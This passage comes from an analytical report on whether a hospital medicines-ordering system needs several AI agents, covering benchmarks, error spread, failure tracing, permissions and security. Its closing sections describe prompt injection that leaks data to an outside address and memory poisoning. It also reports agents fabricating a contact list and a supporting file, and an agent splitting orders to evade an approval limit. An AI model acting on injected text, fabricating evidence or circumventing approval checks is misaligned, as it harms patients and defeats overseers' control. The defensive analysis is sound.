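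With five tasks, the orchestrated system got 90.6% right and the single agent 73.1%. With 80 tasks, the figures were 65.3% and 16.6%. The gap in token use was larger still. With GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the four models, the single agent used 3.9 million tokens on 80 tasks and the orchestrated system used 60,000. The single agent used so many because the harness resends its whole history to the model at every call.

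This is good evidence against putting 80 unrelated jobs into one context, but weak evidence for teamwork, because no worker needed another worker's result. A plain script that starts a fresh agent for each task would separate the contexts just as well, but Klang and colleagues did not test one. GPT-4.1-mini scored 96% in both conditions when the batch held only five tasks. With two of the weaker models, many of the large single-agent batches returned no usable answer, which complicates the comparison.

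The workload was simulated, and the scoring program accepted only exact matches with a known answer. Even the orchestrated system got about 28 of 80 tasks wrong at full load, so neither design was fit to run unsupervised. According to Mount Sinai's *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care*, tests with real-time patient data come next. In it, Omar argues that an orchestrator also makes errors traceable because it logs every step. That is useful, but a harness can log a single agent's tool calls too.

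### Anthropic's research system and the cost in tokens

Anthropic also reports that, on an internal evaluation of its Research feature, Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found them by dividing the companies among its workers, while the single agent searched one company at a time and failed.

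Research is a live product, but the 90.2% gain comes from a private Anthropic test whose underlying scores are not public. If the test was marked out of 100, the single agent can't have scored above 53, because a 90.2% gain on a higher score would exceed 100. That would put its score near or within the range where the scaling study also finds gains.

Anthropic did not hold the token budget equal either. Its agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. The often-quoted 15 is relative to a chat, so moving from one agent to several multiplies token use by a little under four. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem.

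Medical results look less favourable. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review of agents for analysing tissue samples, cites a benchmark in which general clinical agents gained a statistically insignificant 0.5% to 8.9% in accuracy while using 10 to 100 times as many tokens. Published figures for token use have different baselines, so interpreting one requires knowing what it was compared with.

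| Source | What it compares | Cost in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Centralised team with one agent, per success | About 3 times as many |
| Anthropic, Research feature | Several agents with a chat | About 15 times as many |
| Anthropic, 2026 guidance | Several agents with one, on equivalent tasks | 3 to 10 times as many |
| Yang and Shi | Team with one agent, output tokens under a cap | About 3 to 6 times as many |
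| Klang and colleagues | Orchestrated workers with one overloaded agent, 80 tasks | Up to 65 times fewer |

### Why the results differ

A team that uses four times the tokens ought to be compared with one agent that also has four times the tokens. The simplest way to spend them is to run the same model several times and take the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, splits a team's apparent gain accordingly. If $p_{\text{team}}$ is the team's accuracy, $p_{\text{one}}$ is the accuracy of a single run, and $f$ is the best accuracy available without communication for the team's budget, then

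$$p_{\text{team}} - p_{\text{one}} = \underbrace{(p_{\text{team}} - f)}_{\text{coordination}} + \underbrace{(f - p_{\text{one}})}_{\text{extra compute}}$$

In one study that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analyses, a single run averaged 67.0%, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote over five separate answers 74.7%. The vote measures the effect of extra compute without discussion. On that basis, the debate's 4.5-point lead over the single run combines a gain of about 7.6 points from extra compute with a loss of about 3 from the discussion itself. Across nine studies, teams beat a single run in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared once the single model could answer repeatedly. Most of these comparisons used question-answering tests, where taking a vote is easier than it is for research reports.

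The Mount Sinai result needs another explanation, since the orchestrated system used fewer tokens. Models often become less accurate as their context fills up, and splitting the work gives each agent a short context. In exchange, each handoff can lose information. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, put both effects in one model. For a job of $L$ steps, with $c_0$ tokens of instructions and $k$ more tokens added at each step, one agent's probability of success $S$ satisfies

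$$-\log S = \sum_{t=1}^{L} g(c_0 + kt)$$

where $g$ is the loss at a given context length. A team's agents each start again from a short context, but the team pays a fixed loss $h$ at every handoff. Splitting the job pays once the loss it avoids exceeds the total cost of the handoffs.

Anchan and Sen assume illustrative values under which one agent completes a four-step job about 95% of the time, while four agents doing one step each complete it about 90% of the time. At 20 steps, four agents doing five steps each succeed more often, at 71% compared with 57% for one agent. In a small experiment on reconciling a ledger, they used separate measurements of context loss and handoff loss to predict that splitting the work would start to improve results at ten steps. The split system did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they tested nothing shorter than 20.

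*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that a single agent matched or beat five kinds of multi-agent team on questions that require combining several facts, when both had the same budget of thinking tokens. The exception was when the single agent's use of its context was sufficiently impaired.

The three headline results therefore answer different questions. The scaling study holds compute roughly equal and measures what coordination adds, which depends on the task. Klang and colleagues measured what happens to an agent when its context is overfull. Anthropic let a team of agents use more compute on a task that divides easily into separate parts. A hospital could accept all three results and still not know whether its own task needs several agents.

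How well the task is divided matters as well. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026), automatically generated teams rarely beat repeated sampling of one model. On one demanding test with long documents, however, a team that experts had designed for the task raised GPT-5's score from 57.0% to 96.5% at a similar cost, a clear exception to the 45% threshold. In *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, which used written patient cases, several agents reliably improved the detection of warning signs only when their prompts contained clinical guidelines. In both cases the gain seems to depend on expert knowledge of the task, some of which could go into a single agent's prompt.

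### Whether the results hold for late-2026 models

None of these studies tested the strongest models on sale in December 2026, so their exact numbers probably no longer hold. The scaling study's main results only go up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's 90.2% comes from models released in 2025, and the Mount Sinai study used models that were small or already old when it was published.

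The mechanisms are likely to last longer, though better models should strengthen the case for using one agent on any given task. A stronger model raises one agent's score, which leaves less room for a team to improve on it, and better handling of long contexts lets one agent take on longer tasks before splitting the work becomes worthwhile. Anthropic notes that compaction, in which the harness condenses an agent's history as it grows, is already easing the context limit. It also expects its rules of thumb to change as models improve.

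Some evidence conflicts with this. The expert-designed team that greatly improved GPT-5's results did not significantly improve those of GPT-4o, an older model that kept making calculation and retrieval mistakes in every arrangement. In the scaling study's extra test on BrowseComp-Plus, the best team outscored a single agent by 6.7% with GPT-5.2 and by 38.9% with Gemini 3 Pro, although the two models had the same general capability score. The single-agent scores were 45% for GPT-5.2 and 36% for Gemini 3 Pro. A single agent's score on the task looks like a better guide to whether a team will help than the model's age or reputation, and a hospital can measure that score on whichever model it plans to use.

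No hospital would let an agent prescribe if it were right only 45% of the time. Any agent good enough to consider for high-stakes work is already far above that threshold, so by this rule a hospital should not add more. But the rule concerns average success, and a hospital might accept a slightly lower average in return for fewer dangerous errors. Except for Yang and Shi's count of wrongful changes, these studies barely measure that tradeoff.

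### A decision procedure for the medicines system

The evidence supports starting with one agent and making each additional agent earn its place.

1. Build the simplest version that could work, using ordinary software for fixed steps and one agent for the rest. Measure it on past cases with known answers, and count dangerous errors separately.
2. Find out what causes the errors, and try the cheap remedies first: better prompts, written guidelines, fewer tools, a fresh context for each case, or repeated runs.
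3. Add an agent only for a specific reason. The context may be too full, the parts may be independent, the work may need separate permissions or owners, or the result may need an independent check.
4. Compare the team with one agent on the same cases and at the same token budget. Judge both by their final results.
5. Repeat the comparison when the model changes.

The medicines system as first designed does poorly on this test. Its steps run in sequence, so it resembles the crafting task more than the finance questions. It needs about three tools, while Anthropic's guidance suggests that problems often start at 15 to 20 tools. The order of work never changes, so a script can replace the orchestrator. An ordinary program can look up two drugs in an interaction database. That leaves one agent to read the record and draft the order, and the program checks every proposed drug between those two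 steps.

More agents might help with reading the patient's record. Some patients have a few pages, but others have decades of scanned letters, too much for one context. These documents are easy to split up, so the hospital could give each batch to a separate reader that lists every medicine it finds and where it appears. The script should then keep any medicine that appears on any list. A majority vote would be a mistake, because the warfarin might appear on only one list. Having several copies of one model read the same letter is easier to set up, but they tend to miss the same faint scan, so this may help less than it would if their errors were independent.

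A separate checker is the other plausible addition. Anthropic finds that checking agents work well because they need little of the history, but warns that they tend to approve work after one or two superficial tests. The hospital's checker should receive the draft order and the original record, without the first agent's list, and look for reasons to refuse the order. If it saw only the list, it would miss the warfarin that the first agent left out. It should also be able to block an order, unlike the policy advisor in Yang and Shi's team.

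Differences in permissions could justify using several agents even if accuracy does not improve. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) considers several agents most defensible where the parts really differ, for example in permissions, institutional owners or independently verifiable expertise. Letters from other clinics contain text that the hospital did not write, which is a reason not to let the agent that reads them place orders.

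Comparing the designs takes more cases than most teams expect. Suppose one agent gets two orders in a thousand wrong and the hospital hopes a checker would halve that rate. The hospital would need to run about 23,000 past orders through each design, or roughly twelve days of its prescribing, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. By comparison, each configuration in the scaling study ran on 20 to 100 tasks.

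## How errors spread between agents and how to trace them

From a test on 23,000 past orders, the hospital could learn which design makes fewer mistakes, but not how any particular mistake got through. To keep the medicines system from missing another letter like the one about warfarin, the hospital has to know why it missed that one, because a second reader, a better form and a stricter checker each fix a different kind of failure.

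In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled the catalogue of failures that much later work uses. They studied 150 runs closely and identified 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. Their human annotators agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An LLM annotator, which agreed with the humans less closely (0.77), helped extend the data to 1,642 runs from seven frameworks, all on test tasks. Roughly a third of the failures arose between agents, for example when one withheld information or failed to ask for clarification.

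A failure mode's frequency is a poor guide to whether it needs fixing. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the 14 modes to runs with newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs, but also in 59% of successful ones. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and only 14% of successful ones. It also showed the largest gap between failed and successful runs for the other two models.

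### One unreliable agent in a chain

In 2025, Reid and colleagues illustrated the simplest case of an error spreading between agents with a hypothetical manufacturer. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. Every agent after the first acts sensibly on what it receives. In 2026, Reid and colleagues cited an experiment by Barrak with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

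Small error rates add up quickly in a chain. Suppose a complicated order takes the medicines system 20 steps, counting every search and message, and each step is right 98% of the time. The chance of an order with no errors is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

Now add a checker that reviews every step and catches and corrects 80% of the errors. The error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of a clean order rises to

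$$(1 - 0.02 \times 0.2)^{20} = 0.996^{20} \approx 0.92$$

Both calculations assume that steps fail independently, but real errors cluster in difficult cases. If half the patients have simple records that never cause an error, and the other half have messy records with a 4% error rate at each step, the average error rate is still 2%. The overall share of clean orders is 72%, slightly better than before, but for patients with messy records it is only 44%. The hospital would benefit from reporting results for these patients separately.

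The second calculation also assumes that the checker never rejects correct work. If it wrongly rejected 5% of correct steps, 64% of error-free orders would trigger at least one false alarm. The assumed catch rate of 80% is also generous. *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record* describes a reviewer and a double-checker that read real patients' notes to judge whether orders for blood cultures were appropriate. When the double-checker was warned in its prompt that the reviewer might be wrong, it overrode the reviewer in nearly all cases. With more neutral prompts, the pair recognised 77.4% of the appropriate orders but only 36.1% of the inappropriate ones. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, diagnostic accuracy on benchmark cases was 87.1% with a critic agent and 88.4% without it.

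The 67% figure is probably too pessimistic for tasks with chances to recover, since most errors within a run in the scaling study never reached the final answer. However, nothing later in the medicines system would correct a missed blood thinner.

### Information lost at a handoff

A handoff can fail even when the sender's message is accurate. In another of the invented examples from 2025, an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. A communications agent takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. Demand surges and the substation fails again.

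The usual remedy is a structured handoff, in which the sender fills in a fixed form and the harness checks that it is complete. Reid and colleagues describe a travel assistant that passes a request to a booking agent. When the request is free text and omits the departure airport, the booking agent assumes the trip starts from head office. If the assistant has to use a form instead, the empty field stops the booking until someone supplies the airport. They count structured handoffs among the most valuable controls, and quote GitHub's engineers, who blamed unreliable handoffs on "missing structure, not model capability".

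A form helps only if it has the right fields. A field for "current medicines" would not have helped the patient on warfarin, because the record agent would have filled it in with the medicines it found. A field for documents that the agent could not read might have helped, since one illegible scan would be enough to hold the order. This works only if the agent recognises that the scan is illegible. Forms also leave out any information that has no field, such as a nurse's remark that the patient bruises easily.

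Errors can also spread through shared storage, without any message between agents. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a live public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Claude created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them there wasn't one. The stakes were low, but a hospital could have the same problem if the medicines system saved its list to the patient's record, because the record agent might find its own incomplete list there a month later and treat it as confirmation. Labelling each entry with its author and source would reduce that risk.

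### Shared blind spots

Asking several agents the same question and taking a majority vote looks like an easy way to catch one agent's mistakes. If three agents each err 10% of the time, and independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

or 2.8%. If they always err on the same cases, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the two extra agents have added nothing but cost. (Both figures treat each answer as simply right or wrong.)

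Voters are independent if one being wrong makes the others no more or less likely to be wrong. Agents that run on the same model are rarely independent, because they share its training data and weaknesses, and often have nearly the same prompt. Random sampling varies their wording but does not remove these weaknesses, so all three copies may well misread the same faint scan. Even three different models will repeat the same mistake if it comes from a source they share.

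Most real cases fall somewhere between the two extremes. Suppose the three agents behave like a single agent in a fraction $\rho$ of cases and independently in the rest. The chance of a wrong majority is then

$$0.1\rho + 0.028(1-\rho)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ this is 6.4%. Five agents would lower it to about 5.4%, and adding more copies could never lower it below 5%.

Results from a medical exam suggest that the errors of copies of one model are far from independent. *Collaborative intelligence in AI* describes a council of instances of one model that answered 325 questions from the US medical licensing exam. On 78.2% of the questions, every member was right at first. On ten questions, every member was wrong, and on seven of those they all gave the same wrong answer. If three members erred independently at a rate that fits the 78.2% figure (about 8% each), all three would be expected to be wrong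 on fewer than one question in the whole exam, and a larger council on fewer still. Part of the overlap arises because some questions are harder than others, but difficult cases are also where a hospital would most want a second opinion.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement between different models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The 60% figure is not the $\rho$ of the formula, because it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong.

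Agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is right. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, the median level of agreement was 88% when the majority was right and 56% when it was wrong. But agreement is least reliable on the hardest questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that models agreed unanimously in the first round on 29% of questions in MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions, and 79.0% of those answers were wrong. For a different model on an easier exam, 6.2% of unanimous answers were wrong.

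Giving agents better evidence seems to reduce failures more than adding agents does. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared debates that covered the same questions but differed in one design choice. Letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining facts. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference. For the medicines system, this suggests adding a second source, such as the pharmacy's dispensing records, before adding a second copy of the record agent.

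### Agents that conform to a wrong majority

Unlike blind spots, which exist before agents communicate, conformity starts when agents see each other's answers. Developers train models to be agreeable to users, and this tendency seems to carry over to messages from other agents. An agent with the right answer may then abandon it, or the agent that writes the final answer may discard it.

The most detailed medical evidence comes from Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. They tested six designs in which agents play specialists, discuss a case and settle on an answer. They ran these designs with several models on six sets of text and image questions, for a total of 144 combinations and 14,400 cases. The cases were all benchmark questions, with no real patients or clinicians. An auditing agent followed each discussion and recorded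 ten kinds of failure without intervening.

In 5.11% of cases, at least one agent had the correct answer but the panel kept an incorrect majority view. In one of these, the radiology agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles on an image, but the final answer followed two other agents that had called them normal. The rate was under 4% when the panel combined its answers in the first round, and between 17% and 19% when it did so in the second or third. Later rounds probably contain more of the contested cases, so longer discussion may not be the cause of the increase.

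*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) gives a much higher figure for the suppression of correct minority opinions, 24–38%, citing a study of 3,600 cases by the same research group. That study is apparently an earlier version of the work, and the 5.11% from the larger set should replace its figure.

All of these rates are approximate because the auditor makes errors. Medical experts checked 400 of its verdicts across the ten kinds of failure. They rejected 48 of the 200 positive verdicts, about a quarter, and found six missed failures among the 200 negative ones.

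Agents repeated their initial views during discussion instead of going back to the evidence in 98.42% of cases, a more common problem than overruling a correct minority. In 28.76% of cases, an agent's role served as sufficient justification for the final answer. For one pelvic scan, two specialists kept answer A, but the synthesis gave B, the answer from the agent labelled "Radiology". A label in a prompt gives an agent no additional training, so the hospital should not give an agent's answer extra weight because of its label.

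Pitre and colleagues found a similar pattern outside medicine when they compared 3,211 failed debates between open-weight models with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both sets, but agents recovered more often in the successful debates. A wrong framing of the question persisted in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. The group overrode a correct minority in 11.37% of failed debates with three agents and 17.70% of those with seven. Part of that increase is expected, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one agent with the right answer.

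Discussion does sometimes help. The exam council scored 91.7% by majority vote and 94.7% after discussing the questions on which its members disagreed. The design of the discussion probably matters a great deal, and Reid and colleagues recommend that agents answer before they see one another's views. They also suggest adding a devil's advocate. In *Unanimously Wrong*, however, an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Retrieved counter-evidence reversed 14.0–26.5% of the wrong ones and 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. This is a useful difference, but most wrong answers survived even that. (The test used an instruction, and a separate dissenting agent might do better.)

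Another option is an arbiter that weighs the agents' reasons instead of counting their votes. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a case in which two agents rejected a diagnosis of mastitis and one accepted it. An agent acting as attending physician sided with the agent that accepted it, because its evidence was stronger. But such an arbiter can also overrule a correct majority. A simpler rule may be safer in the medicines system. If any agent reports a dangerous interaction and can cite the document that supports it, the system holds the order until a person has reviewed it.

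### Conflicting goals

In all the failures so far, the agents work towards the same result. Reid and colleagues also describe an invented retailer where one agent keeps products in stock and another limits the cash tied up in them. The stock agent orders more, the cash agent delays the orders, and the stock agent marks everything "critical". When the cash agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, the stock agent splits them into orders of $9,999. The company loses money even though each agent does well on its own measure.

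The medicines system could develop a mild version of this problem. Suppose the hospital judges the drafting agent on how many orders it completes, and the harness lets it resubmit a rejected order with different wording. If attempts are independent, a checker that stops a bad order 80% of the time will let it through within three attempts 49% of the time. Sending every rejected order to a pharmacist would prevent these automatic retries. There is less evidence for this kind of failure than for the others. Reid and colleagues expect it mainly where agents run for a long time without an orchestrator and adapt to one another, which few production systems do now.

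### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

Once an order has gone wrong, the hospital needs to know where. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action of agent $i$ at step $t$ with a correct one, let the later steps adjust, and call the new run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The error is decisive if

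$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If several errors qualify, the earliest counts as the cause. For the patient on warfarin, that is the step where the record agent skipped the letter. However, the definition does not account for design, and one could equally blame the decision to give no other agent access to the record. The definition also fails when harm results from many individually reasonable actions, because correcting any one of them would not prevent the harm.

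Tracing errors by hand is slow and uncertain. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and three experts spent 84 hours annotating them. The experts were unsure about 15–30% of their initial labels. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software backgrounds all chose the same point of failure in 73.88% of cases, and at least two agreed in 95.90%.

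Automated methods have improved since 2025 but still miss the step that caused the failure at least about half the time. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) tested how much the contents of the log matter. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the failures that Zhang and colleagues had collected.

| Source | What the method worked from | Right agent | Right step |
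|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | Logs of outputs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Outputs only | 51% | 16% |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Outputs, inputs and metadata | 62% | 28% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best models | Short runs, about 9 steps | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best models | Long runs, about 29 steps | 82.1% | 39.3% |

Claude Opus 5 was the best model at finding the agent in both of the last two rows. GPT-5.6 Terra was best at finding the step in short runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 was best in long ones. The percentages for long runs are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, so first and second place differ by a single run. Accuracy also depends on how the log is presented. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) turned each log into a map of which steps influenced which others,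 and raised step accuracy on the short runs from 46.40% to 55.20% with the same model.

Models also seem to contain more information about the cause of an error than they give in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of seven small open models. The classifiers found the right step in 37–48% of short runs, while prompting the same models found it in at most 24%. A hospital that rents a commercial model has no access to its activations, so for now this method is mainly useful to researchers.

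These tools can suggest where to look, but an investigator should test the suggestion by correcting the suspected step and rerunning the case. Because agents behave differently from run to run, the investigator also needs to repeat the original run unchanged. If the unchanged run succeeds three times in ten, one success after the correction is weak evidence that the correction fixed the error.

### What the logs must contain

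The largest practical lesson from these results is that logs need to include each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. With only the outputs, an investigator can see that the interaction agent reported no conflict, but can't tell whether the record agent left warfarin off the list or the interaction agent missed the conflict.

For the medicines system, a useful log would include:

- the exact input and output of every agent at every step, including tool calls and their results
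- an identifier for each running copy of an agent, so that two copies of the record agent don't look like one
- the version of the model, prompt and tools in use
- the documents that each agent opened, as they stood at that moment
- every approval, rejection and correction by a person

The hospital also has to keep these logs for runs that appear to succeed, because *MAESTRO* (2026) found that runs with wrong results often finish without any error signal. Reid and colleagues also propose recording how each agent interpreted what it received. Investigators should treat this record as a clue, since a model's written reasoning does not always match what it goes on to do. Even with a complete log, they still have to work out the cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against blaming the last visible error, which shows where the problem surfaced rather than where it began. Finding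 the cause does not by itself settle who is legally responsible.

### Testing in stages

The hospital should find as many of these failures as it can before a patient is at risk. Reid and colleagues propose stages, from simulation to monitored deployment, that let the hospital replace the assumptions in the calculations above with measurements.

The agents should have the same models, prompts and tools in simulation as in real use, since even a small change in wording can alter how a group behaves. Planting errors is the most informative test at this stage. The hospital could delete warfarin from the record agent's output in 100 invented cases and count how often the system stops the order. If it stops 80, the true catch rate probably lies between 71% and 87%. Other runs could delay a reply, return contradictory results from two tools or take an agent offline, but deliberate attacks need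 separate tests.

The hospital can also use planted errors to test its logs and investigators, because it knows what caused the resulting failures. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. To build it, researchers injected an error into each of many successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. Good results on planted errors are necessary but not sufficient, because natural errors may be subtler.

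A sandbox with copies of the hospital's software and old patient records can reveal errors that nobody thought to plant. The next step is a silent trial, in which the system processes live cases and the hospital saves its output without using it. This exposes the agents to records that change while they work, at no risk to patients as long as the system cannot write to patient records.

A limited release might cover one ward, with a pharmacist approving every order. The hospital should count each correction by the pharmacist as a system failure, because otherwise the results will reflect the pharmacist's skill as well as the system's performance. If 3,000 orders pass without a harmful error, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below about one in a thousand. A ward with 50 orders a day would take two months to reach that number. This estimate is valid only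 if someone would have noticed any error, which is doubtful for omissions. A second pharmacist should therefore review the full records of a random sample of patients without seeing the system's list.

Results that differ sharply between stages are a reason to stop and investigate. If the simulation predicted one error in a thousand and the actual rate on the ward is one in fifty, the simulation left out something important, and its other results are suspect too. After any change of model, prompt or tool, the hospital should at least repeat the planted-error tests before the update reaches a ward.

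## Limiting permissions and guarding against hostile input

Planted errors imitate accidents, so they don't test what the medicines system would do with a letter written to mislead it. A hospital receives letters from outside every day. The harm a misleading letter can cause depends on how the agents treat its text and what they are permitted to do afterwards. Permissions are easier to control because ordinary software enforces them.

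### How authority passes from one agent to another

A doctor who requests an antibiotic has the authority to prescribe it, but the agents handling the request have only the part of that authority delegated to them. To let the hospital's other systems check what an agent is allowed to do, each agent has an identity with a set of permissions, and a credential, usually a secret key or token, that proves the identity.

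The quickest arrangement is one shared account that can read and change every patient's record. Everything works on the first day, and any agent that goes wrong can reach everything. Letting each agent log in as the doctor is only a little better, because the record agent then inherits a right to prescribe that it never needs. Least privilege is the rule that each agent gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. One way to apply the rule at each delegation is to grant the overlap of three sets:

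$$\text{access} = U \cap R \cap T$$

Here $U$ is what the person behind the request may do, $R$ is what the agent's role permits, and $T$ is what the task needs. For the record agent, $U$ might cover the records of every patient on the doctor's ward, $R$ might allow only reading, and $T$ might cover one patient's record for the next five minutes. The overlap of the three is permission to read that one record for five minutes.

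A system that ignores $U$ is vulnerable to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with little access gets a trusted agent to misuse the agent's greater access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five partner agencies, describes a hypothetical agent with broad write access for installing software patches. A user outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, because its own permissions allow the deletion and nothing checks the user's. In the medicines system, a ward clerk who is not allowed to prescribe could obtain a prescription by asking the orchestrator for one. The order would look normal in the log because it came from a trusted agent.

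If the harness ignores $T$ and checks permissions only when it starts, an agent can keep using an approval that no longer applies. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking every request and replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire when the job ends. They also want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity in a registry, with access denied to any agent that isn't listed. No agent should be able to widen its own privileges, or pass authority on without an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. For one order, that record would show what the doctor authorized the orchestrator to do, and what the orchestrator then authorized the record agent to do.

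Checking the doctor's permissions doesn't protect against a hostile letter, because the agents that read it are working for a doctor who is allowed to prescribe. The limits on the agents' roles and tasks have to contain the damage instead.

### A permission table for the medicines system

The same guidance suggests separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". The table below applies that idea to the hospital. It includes the independent checker proposed earlier, and an ordinary program with no language model has the power to send orders.

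| Component | Reading | Drafting | Irreversible writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The doctor's request and the status of each task | Assignments, from fixed templates | None |
| Record agent | One patient's record, including scanned letters | A list of medicines, each with its source | None |
| Interaction agent | The list, the proposed drug and the interaction database | A report of conflicts | None |
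| Drafting agent | The request, the list and the report, but no letters | An unsigned order in a holding area | None |
| Checker | The draft and the original record | A hold, with reasons | None |
| Order program | The draft and a record of a person's approval | None | Sends that one order, once |

Three kinds of action count as irreversible here: sending an order, deleting an entry from a record, and sending anything outside the hospital. Staff can still cancel an order until a nurse gives the drug, though. No component can delete records or edit logs. The agents that read letters have no email or web access, because an agent that can read private data and send messages can leak the data.

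Because of this separation, the drafting agent never sees the letters and cannot catch warfarin that the record agent missed. The checker can, but reading the letters exposes it to the same hostile text, so it is only allowed to hold orders. A hostile letter might cause it to raise no objection, which leaves the order no safer than if there were no checker, or to hold a good order, which takes up some of a pharmacist's time.

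Permissions also don't protect against false information. If a forged letter gives the wrong dose of a current medicine, the draft will be wrong even if every agent stays within its permissions.

### How hostile text gets from one agent to the next

Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because a model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. With a single agent, the harness can at least track which text came from the user and which came from a tool. In a team, that distinction can disappear when an orchestrator copies part of one worker's report into the next worker's assignment, and the next worker treats the whole assignment as coming from its user.

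*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "boundary laundering" and demonstrates it on a simulated recruitment system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running on GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One entry in the database contained a hostile instruction, and the notification agent also emailed the summary to an outside address.

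All three agents had a strong defence called CaMeL, which splits an agent into a planning model and a reading model. The planning model receives only the user's instruction and writes a complete program of tool calls. The reading model processes untrusted content but can't call tools, so hostile text in that content cannot add a step to the program. In the experiment, the database agent and the orchestrator followed the same programs with and without the attack. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planning model then read the hostile text as part of its instructions.

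Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that this weakness is general for hierarchical teams. Suppose one agent has a tool that returns untrusted text. If the agent has a worker below it, some request will lead it to write an assignment that depends on the tool's result. If it has an orchestrator above it, some request will lead the orchestrator to call it again with an instruction based on its previous answer. In both cases, untrusted text ends up in an instruction. The proof assumes that agents accept requests flexible enough to create such a sequence. A hospital can break that assumption with a script that fills fixed templates and never pastes a worker's free text into an assignment, which is another reason to replace the orchestrator with a script.

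Shared memory can carry hostile text from one run to the next. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, describe memory poisoning, in which false content in an agent's stored notes influences its later tasks. *AgentCanary* (2026) describes how text planted once in a shared file or web page can affect several agents over many runs. Labelling stored entries with their source also helps here, but only if agents keep the label when they summarise hostile text.

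### How often attacks succeed

Published attack success rates range from zero to above 90%, depending on the model, what the attacker controls and what counts as success. All the tests below used simulated tasks or sandboxes.

Three of the studies attacked teams of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues took an existing test of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, divided its tools among an orchestrator and two to four workers, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) tested pipelines that ran on models including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) attacked a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. However, its models date from 2024, and it reports the worst result among three models for each type of attack.

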